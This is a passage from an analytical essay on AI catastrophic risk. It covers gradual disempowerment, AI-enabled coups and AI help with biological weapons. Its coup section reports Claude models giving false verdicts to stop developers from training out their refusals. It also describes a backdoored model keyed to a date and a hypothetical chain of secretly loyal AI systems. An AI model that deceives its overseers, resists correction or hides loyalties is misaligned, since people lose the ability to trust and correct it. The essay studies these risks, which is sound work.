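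Past resistance is only limited reassurance, because the looms and threshing machines stayed in use despite it. The screenwriters did better, but their strike put pressure on the studios only because the studios still needed writers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers still depend on human labour, which is a reason not to postpone dealing with the problem. Jedlička doesn't expect a peaceful correction. People whose incomes depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it, and those who have lost jobs or independence because of AI could organise against them.

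### Is slow harm likelier than a takeover?

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI's unreliability makes a takeover unlikely but a slower loss of control more likely. Skorburg thinks any AI takeover would require systems to perform reliably for a long time despite setbacks and opposition. A system that completes a task 80 percent of the time will succeed at least once in four tries 99.8 percent of the time, but in all four only 41 percent of the time. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right 78 percent of the time on a single attempt but only 29 percent of the time on five attempts in a row.

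To make AI reliable enough for ordinary work, organisations usually have to rebuild that work around it. Waymo's driverless taxis, for instance, began in suburbs of Phoenix with new roads and predictable weather. Skorburg worries that similar rebuilding elsewhere will hand over decisions in ways that are hard to reverse.

The figures are a good reason to doubt that one AI agent could carry out a long secret plan. They are weaker evidence about large groups of agents, because an attacker often needs only one success. At Hugging Face, one of roughly 1,200 agents found the credentials that started the attack. Unreliability also slows the replacement of human workers, so it delays the gradual loss of human influence as well as a sudden takeover. Skorburg's argument makes slow harm look more likely than takeover for now, but that could be only because takeover is very unlikely.

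### Competition in place of motives

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to seek power. It also doesn't require superintelligence, since employers would replace people with AI that did most jobs better or more cheaply. Superintelligence could even help people keep their influence by giving them excellent advice, which Davidson's objections rely on heavily. But the argument does require AI to take over nearly all the work that gives people bargaining power.

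This argument uses competition, rather than the instrumental convergence of the power-seeking argument, to explain how humans lose influence. Suppose two groups of firms each have half of a market. Firms in the first group replace people whenever doing so is profitable and grow by 10 percent a year, while firms in the second group protect their staff and grow by 5 percent. The first group's share rises to about 80 percent after 30 years and about 91 percent after 50, even though no firm has changed its goals or tried to dominate the others.

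The arguments from instrumental convergence and from competition both start from the idea that resources are useful for almost any purpose. Omohundro and Bostrom expect a rational agent to recognise this and pursue resources. Gallow and Thorstad reply that the agent might have better things to do, or might mind hurting people. That reply is less effective against the argument from competition, because a firm that holds back, for whatever reason, still falls behind firms that don't. The argument from competition therefore applies something like the weak convergence claim to organisations instead of machines. It doesn't need the strong claim, because it doesn't require any organisation to accept the ruin of humanity for the sake of its own success.

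*What failure looks like* contains versions of both arguments. The first half, about goals that are easy to measure, doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. In the second half, Christiano worries about "influence-seeking" patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, which tend to spread because they expand their own influence. He says the problem could arise inside one computer or across a whole economy. But he expects such patterns in AI partly because a wide variety of goals could lead to them, which is instrumental convergence.

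Some people go further and treat institutions as agents. A commenter in the online discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* claims that "memeplexes/superagents", such as nationalism, already drive much of AI development through people who overestimate their own control. The argument from competition doesn't depend on this claim and is easier to test without it.

How much competition matters depends on how much restraint slows growth. If protecting staff reduced annual growth from 10 percent to 9.5, less restrained firms that started with half the market would have only 56 percent of it after 50 years. Davidson complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* is too abstract to show how strong the incentives to harm people would be, and this calculation shows why their strength matters. Governments can also change which firms succeed. Factories that employed children had lower costs,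 but many countries banned child labour anyway. Such rules are harder to establish between rival states because no higher government can enforce an agreement.

### Could people take their influence back?

The argument is a strong warning that ordinary people could lose bargaining power, since even partial automation can weaken a strike. But this loss would be an existential risk only if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence, and they must permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. People could lose influence while remaining numerous and prosperous, and even while keeping formal authority over institutions they no longer controlled, yet still be able to regain it later.

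Supporters of the argument give reasons why the loss might last. Christiano expects that states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might also forget how to run things without AI, as the endoscopists lost some of their skill. These obstacles would make recovery slow and expensive, but people can relearn skills, and rival states can sometimes agree to slow down together. Jedlička adds that the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI is unlikely to change them all in the same way. If one of them kept people in charge, the loss wouldn't be global.

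Automated armies and police are a more serious obstacle, because people might not be able to overthrow a government that no longer needed human soldiers. But if these forces obey a small group of people, that group has kept its influence, and the result is much like a deliberate seizure of power, except that nobody had to plan it. If they obey no one, the argument has to explain why they keep resisting human orders. The usual explanation is that keeping control helps them achieve their goals, which is an appeal to instrumental convergence.

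All of humanity could permanently lose control even without instrumental convergence if each AI system faithfully followed the rules of its own institution and nobody had the authority or support to change those rules everywhere at once. Bureaucracies already work a little like this, and people have often reformed or abolished them. But those bureaucracies all needed human staff, so we can learn little from those cases about a bureaucracy that doesn't.

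## People seizing power with AI

Competition could leave a few people in charge of automated armies and ministries without anyone having planned it, but someone could also take power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

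### Why a coup needs accomplices

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other powerful members of the state to remove the government. Its leader needs people to drive the tanks, guard the prisoners and keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse or warn the government, so the leader has to convince them that the plot will succeed and that they will gain by joining it. To stay in power after the coup, dictators still depend on soldiers, workers, and the officials who collect taxes and run the ministries.

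Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 97 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 percent. If machines that always obeyed replaced 90 of them, the chance would rise to about 74 percent. Real plots can survive a few refusals, and officers often wait to see which side is winning instead of deciding independently. Replacing officers with machines would still leave fewer people who could stop the plot by refusing.

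AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would take away their power to stop a coup by refusing to help. A plotter wouldn't have to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building while tens of thousands of people gathered outside to protect it. The plotters prepared to storm the building, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, refused because they expected a massacre. Some tank crews had already changed sides.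 On 21 August the defence minister withdrew his troops, and the coup collapsed.

In Chile in 1973, the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. His coalition had won 44 percent of the vote six months earlier, up from 36 percent in 1970, but that support couldn't keep him in power without the military. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses this coup as an analogy for a sudden AI takeover, but the coup is more direct evidence of what human plotters can do when soldiers obey them.

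An automated assault unit could have changed the outcome in Moscow, depending on whom it obeyed. If it followed the head of the KGB, it would probably have taken the building. If it followed President Gorbachev, the plotters couldn't have used it, but he could later have used it against his own opponents. If it followed the law, it would have had to work out what the law required. The plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president, a fellow plotter, had taken over. The Soviet constitution allowed the vice-president to take over when the president couldn't do his job, so the legality of the plotters' orders depended on whether Gorbachev was really ill.

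The coup failed partly because of the refusals, but also because the plotters didn't arrest Yeltsin in the first hours and hesitated to order bloodshed. Obedient machines would not have made them more ruthless, though a good AI adviser might have told them to arrest Yeltsin first.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The most direct way to prevent refusals is to build AI systems that openly answer to one leader. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed forces, where drones and robots could replace soldiers. They expect armies to be cautious about making this change, but think competition between countries could rush them. A head of state could also press for military AI to put his commands above the law.

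Even without robot soldiers, a leader could use loyal AI systems in ministries and police forces to watch opponents, censor them and look for ways to prosecute them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which connects research on coups to AI, notes that democracies now erode more often through leaders extending their own powers than through classic coups. Such leaders rely more on officials than on military force, so automating the civil service could matter as much as automating the army.

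A plotter's own supporters would have reason to worry too. Rulers normally have to keep rewarding the people who brought them to power, because those people could switch to a rival. A ruler with an AI workforce could discard them. Officers who understood this would have good reason to refuse to help while the plotter still needed them, but each might hope to be among the few the ruler kept.

An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly working for one person. Developers can copy a system as often as they like, so a few compromised systems could supply a whole workforce. Davidson and colleagues imagine that in 2030 Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. Security tests miss the loyalty as it passes from one generation to the next,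 and eventually the army's robots surround the White House on his orders.

Researchers have built simple systems with hidden behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic published an experiment in which a model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But reacting to a date is much easier than serving one person's interests for years and judging when it is safe to act.

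Plotters could also gain an advantage by keeping the strongest AI systems to themselves. These systems could design weapons, plan the seizure of power and search the constitution for loopholes, without human staff who might raise the alarm. The systems could also hack the state's own military robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that enemies would find such an attack especially attractive because it gives the attacker control of the weapons instead of just disabling them.

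### Who checks the people in charge?

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to search models for hidden loyalties, and to adopt security strong enough to stop even insiders from tampering with training. They also want several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems. They argue that governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

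Many rulers already divide their forces similarly, such as between an army and a presidential guard, so that no one commander can take over. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that dividing AI systems helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. An army that bought drones from three suppliers would gain little protection if all the drones ran on one cloud company's computers. This could easily happen, since *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

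The auditors also have to be independent of the people they audit. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A board might catch an engineer who had tampered with a model, but it offers much weaker protection against a chief executive. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest danger of hidden loyalties comes from leaders inside AI projects.

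A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but think that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. One reader of their post worried that politicians who feared a coup would put their own allies in charge of AI companies, so the warning could encourage the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

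### When obedience is the danger

The power-seeking argument is about AI systems that disobey people, whereas a coup plotter needs systems that obey. If "alignment" means that an AI reliably does what its operator wants, progress on alignment makes a machine takeover less likely but makes AI more useful to a plotter. For example, a general would hesitate to use drones against the government if he couldn't trust them to follow his orders.

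One remedy is to give machines something like the conscience of the Alpha officers, as Anthropic has tried to do in the constitution it wrote for its model Claude. Its main writers include Askell and Carlsmith, the philosopher who set out the six premises of the power-seeking argument. According to Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, the document compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful demonstrators. It tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

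But an AI that refuses orders on moral grounds might also resist correction. In the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models gave false verdicts to stop a developer from training moral refusals out of later models, including refusals to help with mass surveillance. The models were deceiving their overseers, though people who fear a coup might admire the motive. Readers of *AI-enabled coups* disagreed about this trade-off. One argued that people must always be able to adjust an AI's values, in case those values turn out to be terrible. Another replied that AI needs some values of its own to resist people who try to subvert it.

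The conflict is smaller than it looks, because an AI can refuse without deception or sabotage. The Alpha officers stopped the assault by staying out of it and didn't have to seize power themselves. An AI that openly declined to help with a coup, but otherwise let people inspect and retrain it, would still deprive a plotter of its labour.

A model's refusal to help someone seize power protects people only as long as nobody can get a version without the refusals. Developers make such versions for internal use, and OpenAI ran its test of hacking skills without many of the usual safeguards. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader asked why companies should train fully compliant models at all. One reply was that companies could plausibly avoid training them except for particular tests, and delete those models afterwards.

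Training AI to obey the law is another option, but it works less well against a leader who changes the law first. Leaders who extend their own powers often do so through legislation and friendly courts, so a law-abiding AI might help with each step.

### Would rivals or institutions stop it?

Rival companies and states with similar AI could stop someone from seizing power. If several companies supply a country's police, courts and armed forces, a plotter who controls one company's systems has to overcome the others. This protection lasts as long as the rivals' AI stays about equally capable, but one of them might pull far ahead.

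*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a lead in capability can grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. But suppose AI speeds up AI research, so that successive doublings take 12 months, six months, three months and six weeks. The leader then goes from 1.25 times as capable as its rival to five times as capable, while staying six months ahead. The gap would stop widening once progress slowed, and the rival might steal the leader's methods before then. A company that is five times as capable on some measure also might not be able to defeat an army.

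Even a rival foreign government with excellent AI might be neither willing nor able to reverse a coup in a country with nuclear weapons.

Another objection is that institutions adapt, as courts, parliaments and the press have survived other powerful technologies. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar replies that these checks developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that a leader with a vast, fast AI workforce might get around them. This is a reason to doubt that institutions will adapt, but it doesn't show that they won't. Plotters would also have to work with factories, roads and armies that operate at human speed, and every delay would give their opponents more time. The countermeasures are themselves a form of adaptation, and whether governments adopt them in time is a political question.

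### Models that companies keep to themselves

In 2026, much of the argument has been about AI that companies use internally but don't sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies could develop abilities once limited to states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without democratic checks. It also warned that a government could unintentionally lose power by coming to depend on a company's systems. The unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face shows that companies can hold powerful hacking tools that nobody outside them has examined.

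Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company pulled far ahead, only its own systems could defend anyone against its systems. A government that bought them would depend on systems that might secretly obey the company's chief executive. If the company kept them to itself, it might use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra says this danger exists even if the AI isn't misaligned, but her scenario depends heavily on AI progress becoming very fast.

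She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party checking both. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, also favours wider access. He takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but thinks that limiting access for safety's sake lets a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. Wider access would also make the models available to criminals and terrorists. Giving independent inspectors access to internal models would expose a plot without putting the models on sale.

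Governments may be more dangerous than companies. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk comes from heads of government. In the two most likely scenarios, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Scenarios involving only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers are largely gut estimates, and they assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, but the point about governments doesn't depend on the exact figures. Relying on the state to restrain companies therefore has a weakness, since state control could give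 a president the same systems that a chief executive would otherwise have misused.

### Human motives in place of machine motives

The argument about coups doesn't depend on either the weak or the strong convergence claim, because it doesn't require AI systems to want anything for themselves. The motive to seize power comes from people, and many have acted on it. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted more than 450 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful.

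Thorstad's observation that hardly anyone pursues control of the world is less reassuring here, because the strong convergence claim concerns a wide range of agents, while a coup needs only one determined leader. If 50 people each get an opportunity to attempt a coup, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of taking it, the chance that at least one tries is about 40 percent. People who reach the top of governments and companies may also be more ambitious than most.

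Franzen shows how someone can reject the threat of AI seizing power and still accept the threat of people seizing power with AI. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity, which the orthogonality thesis denies. He adds that people could fight a hostile AI with comparably powerful AI systems aligned with humans. Whether those systems would help against a coup depends on which humans they obey.

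The case depends more on superintelligence. AI could replace many soldiers and officials once it did their jobs about as well as they do, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that digital surveillance already helps rulers suppress opposition. But Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. In their scenarios of exclusive access, millions of superintelligent systems work for one person.

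The danger from plotters also overlaps with the danger from AI systems themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* notes that a plotter would have to trust AI systems with a great deal of power, and couldn't easily find people to supervise them because most people would oppose the plot. If those systems had aims of their own, the plotter would have made it much easier for them to take over. That danger does depend on the systems' motives, so anyone adding up the risks shouldn't count it twice.

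A coup in one country would be terrible, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if its effects spread across the world and became permanent. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died, the army deserted or a foreign power invaded. AI could reduce the first two threats to a regime, because machines could keep following a ruler's orders, even after the ruler died. Foreign powers would still be an obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might first seize the country that led in AI and expand from there. AI that could replace enough soldiers and officials might be sufficient to seize that country, but defeating every other state would probably require AI much closer to superintelligence.

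## Biological weapons made with AI help

Biological weapons are the clearest case of misuse because someone who only wants to kill many people might need only an AI system that can give detailed, extended advice on biology. A coup plotter needs AI systems that can replace thousands of soldiers and officials.

### An argument in five steps

The argument is a chain, and an attack succeeds only if every link holds.

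1. Somebody wants to cause mass death with a biological weapon.
2. That person lacks the skill to make one.
3. An AI system supplies enough of the missing skill.
4. The person carries out the physical work.
5. Defences fail, so nobody stops the attack or contains the disease.

Other arguments about misuse, such as those about cyberattacks, have the same form. A person wants to cause harm, an AI system removes an obstacle, and the remaining obstacles are too weak to stop that person. No step involves the AI system's goals, so these arguments need neither convergence claim. They don't require superintelligence either, since AI companies were already worried about models they released in 2025.

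Researchers can study most of the steps separately, though they have to use harmless stand-ins for the physical work. They mainly try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with other public tools such as a search engine.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which step AI helps with. Suppose 50 people attempt such an attack over a decade. Ten percent of them learn enough to have a chance, 2 percent of those manage the physical work, and defences then fail half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05 per decade, or one every 200 years. If AI raises the share who learn enough to 80 percent, the expected rate rises to one every 25 years. But if only one in a thousand of those who learn enough can do the physical work, the rate is one every 500 years, even with AI's help. Much of the dispute is therefore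 about the physical work.

### What the models know

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 percent right and beat 94 percent of the experts.

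The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, describes the test as measuring relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The questions also come from experts, whereas a novice might ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from Scale Labs, tested how much AI models help novices with biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy spent two months on written and multiple-choice biology questions, and 47 people who could program worked on computing tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices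 did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

These effects are large, but the study took place entirely on a computer. The results support the third step of the argument but do not settle the fourth.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work found no such benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. They worked alone and without instructions. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

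With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the people with AI to succeed and 12 percent of those without it. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

People with AI showed signs of a smaller benefit. They got further through the tasks, and 69 percent of them kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help, but not the fourfold effect that Scale Labs found in on-screen tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

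Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) explain in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that one task required people to choose the right materials before they began, which is a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, because the right items were among those they requested. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method. Twelve of those 29, or 41 percent, completed the task.

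The models had often given bad advice at this point, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Sixty people requested materials. If all of them had chosen well and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work, and it covers only one task. Still, the 2025 result is a poor guide to how much a current model would help.

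Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Most participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 to spend. Some had an unreleased AI model and others had only public tools, and the experts who graded the plans didn't know which had been written with the model. The model made no material difference to the biological plans. It made a material difference only to the radiological plans, and the developers added safeguards in that category before release.

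This result counts against the idea that any capable model turns a novice into a serious threat. But nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have happened. Novices have done the physical work in very few studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a pilot too small to give a significant result.

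### How strong a barrier is hands-on skill?

Sceptics argue that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A chatbot can explain a procedure but can't give anyone steady hands or an eye for unhealthy cells. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that AI companies' tests arguably fail to measure such physical bottlenecks and so don't fully answer the most sceptical position.

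Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. It later killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with nerve gas. However, the cult had no expert it could ask why its biological work was going wrong, and the Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to give that kind of troubleshooting help.

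In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the importance of tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the work involves living material and can fail for reasons that are hard to see.

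Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on attackers being inexperienced. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among themselves and their colleagues. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports their argument. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Nearly everyone failed the later tasks, however, so hands-on skill seems to be a serious barrier at some steps and a low one at others.

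The barrier may also fall as laboratories become automated. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, stock it and fix some failures, and the experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. The laboratory shows how an AI system might one day help with the fourth step directly, although, as Turner points out, it doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

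A real attacker would face obstacles that the trials left out. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, and simplified some of the tasks. An attacker would have to find a place to work, obtain supplies without alarming anyone and join all the stages together. The attacker's overall chance of success is therefore lower than the trial's completion rates, with or without AI.

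### Who would want to do it?

Very few people want to start an epidemic, and most of those who do have no training in biology. The person behind the best-known modern biological attack in the United States probably had such training. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them.

That case suggests that trials with novices may be testing the wrong people. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and do the laboratory work, and might need AI's help with only one or two difficulties. An AI system could give that help long before it could guide a beginner through the whole process. If so, a trial that finds no benefit for novices is weak evidence that the danger hasn't begun.

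The reply is that there are far more novices than trained biologists. If one American in a million wants to cause mass death, that makes 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 of a person among roughly 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. A trained attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

Smaller advantages can multiply into a ratio that large. If there are three separate hurdles, and the trained person is 12 times as likely to clear each one, the combined advantage is 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728. But 5 to 7 percent of the novices in the 2025 trial completed the central tasks, so even someone certain to succeed would have been at most about 20 times as likely to complete them. Which group is more dangerous depends on hurdles that nobody has measured, and AI could change the answer by helping one group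 more than the other.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring uplift separately for different kinds of user. Lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn information into action. Insiders can get around checks that would stop others. State weapons programmes already have extensive knowledge, so AI may add relatively little, but a small improvement could matter more to a programme with specialists and advanced equipment.

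Companies now have some evidence about how trained people use their models. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Scientists also study dangerous organisms to defend against them, so risky research doesn't prove that someone wants to hurt people. But the cases show how hard the first step is to measure, because a company can see what people ask but can usually only guess why.

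### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. It had not established that the model needed them, but it "could not rule out the need". In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Anthropic was specifically worried that Claude might help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon, and that "we want to bias towards caution". OpenAI made a similar decision later that year about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, calling its safeguards precautionary and saying it had no definitive evidence that they were necessary.

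These decisions don't prove that the models were dangerous, though people sometimes cite them as proof. A company may be unable to rule out a danger because its model is close to dangerous, or because its tests are too crude to show whether it is. Epoch AI complains that companies publish so little about most of their biological tests that outsiders can't know what the tests measure.

A precaution can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely. Anthropic puts AI-assisted biological attacks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". If safeguards cost little and an attack could kill a million people, even a small reduction in its probability would justify them.

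Anthropic uses separate AI systems to check users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of harmful biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear information. It also has more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who had them could run Claude without these filters. One measure limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes the weights harder to steal because the file is so large.

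Anthropic's protections are meant to stop long, detailed assistance and methods that reliably defeat all the filters. Anthropic doesn't try to block single facts that anyone can look up. Its security measures are meant for capable criminals and terrorists, not for the best-equipped states. The filters sometimes block legitimate scientists.

Other gaps are outside any one company's control. Nearly 90 percent of the participants in the Scale Labs study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public. A survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found safeguards in only 3 percent.

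Society therefore also needs defences that don't depend on the AI system. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but AI tools can redesign a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembles the original. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four updated screening programs against such redesigns. Two exceeded US government guidelines, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still considers new methods urgent, because the redesigns will improve too. Even so, defenders can test and repair this part of the fifth step before an attack, which is much harder to do with an AI system's hidden motives.

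### From mass death to extinction

The case that biological weapons made with AI help could cause mass death is fairly strong. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, so a disease can do harm on that scale. Even if the chance of an attack is only 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 26 percent.

Most of the evidence concerns events much smaller than human extinction. Gupta and colleagues set their threshold for a serious attack at 100 casualties, and laws that name biological harm use similar thresholds. An attack that killed everyone alive would kill 81 million times as many people. A finding that AI helps with the smaller attack would be very weak evidence that it could help with the larger one.

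Experts disagree about how serious the danger is. MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that the heads of AI companies include AI-designed biological weapons among their scenarios for the end of humanity, while many scientists think existing measures are enough. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a middle position from an international group of experts, who warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse and that this could create "major public health risks".

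It would be hard to cause human extinction with a disease. The disease would have to reach remote islands, polar research stations and submarines, and kill even the most resistant people. Survivors would avoid one another once they understood what was happening, and scientists would work on treatments, probably with AI's help. A pandemic that killed 99 percent of humanity would still leave about 81 million people alive.

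A biological attack that left survivors could still be existential if they never recovered. Showing that they wouldn't recover requires a further argument about farming, knowledge and political order after a collapse. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third or more of its people, but it didn't depend on power grids and global trade then. Nobody knows how well a modern society would recover from much larger losses.

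Fewer people would also want to carry out an attack as the goal becomes more extreme. Most terrorists want to help some group of people, or at least to be remembered by somebody, and killing everyone would defeat both aims. A few people do want humanity to end, but they would need a far more capable weapon than someone who wanted to kill thousands would. Making one might require biology well beyond what today's experts can do, so the argument for extinction risk may depend on something close to superintelligence, even though the argument for mass-casualty risk doesn't.

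A forecast that a biological attack will kill everyone may depend on instrumental convergence, if the forecaster has in mind an AI attacker pursuing its own goals. A person who releases a disease can do little about the people who survive it, but the AI that releases biological weapons in AI 2027 has both the means and a reason to kill the survivors.
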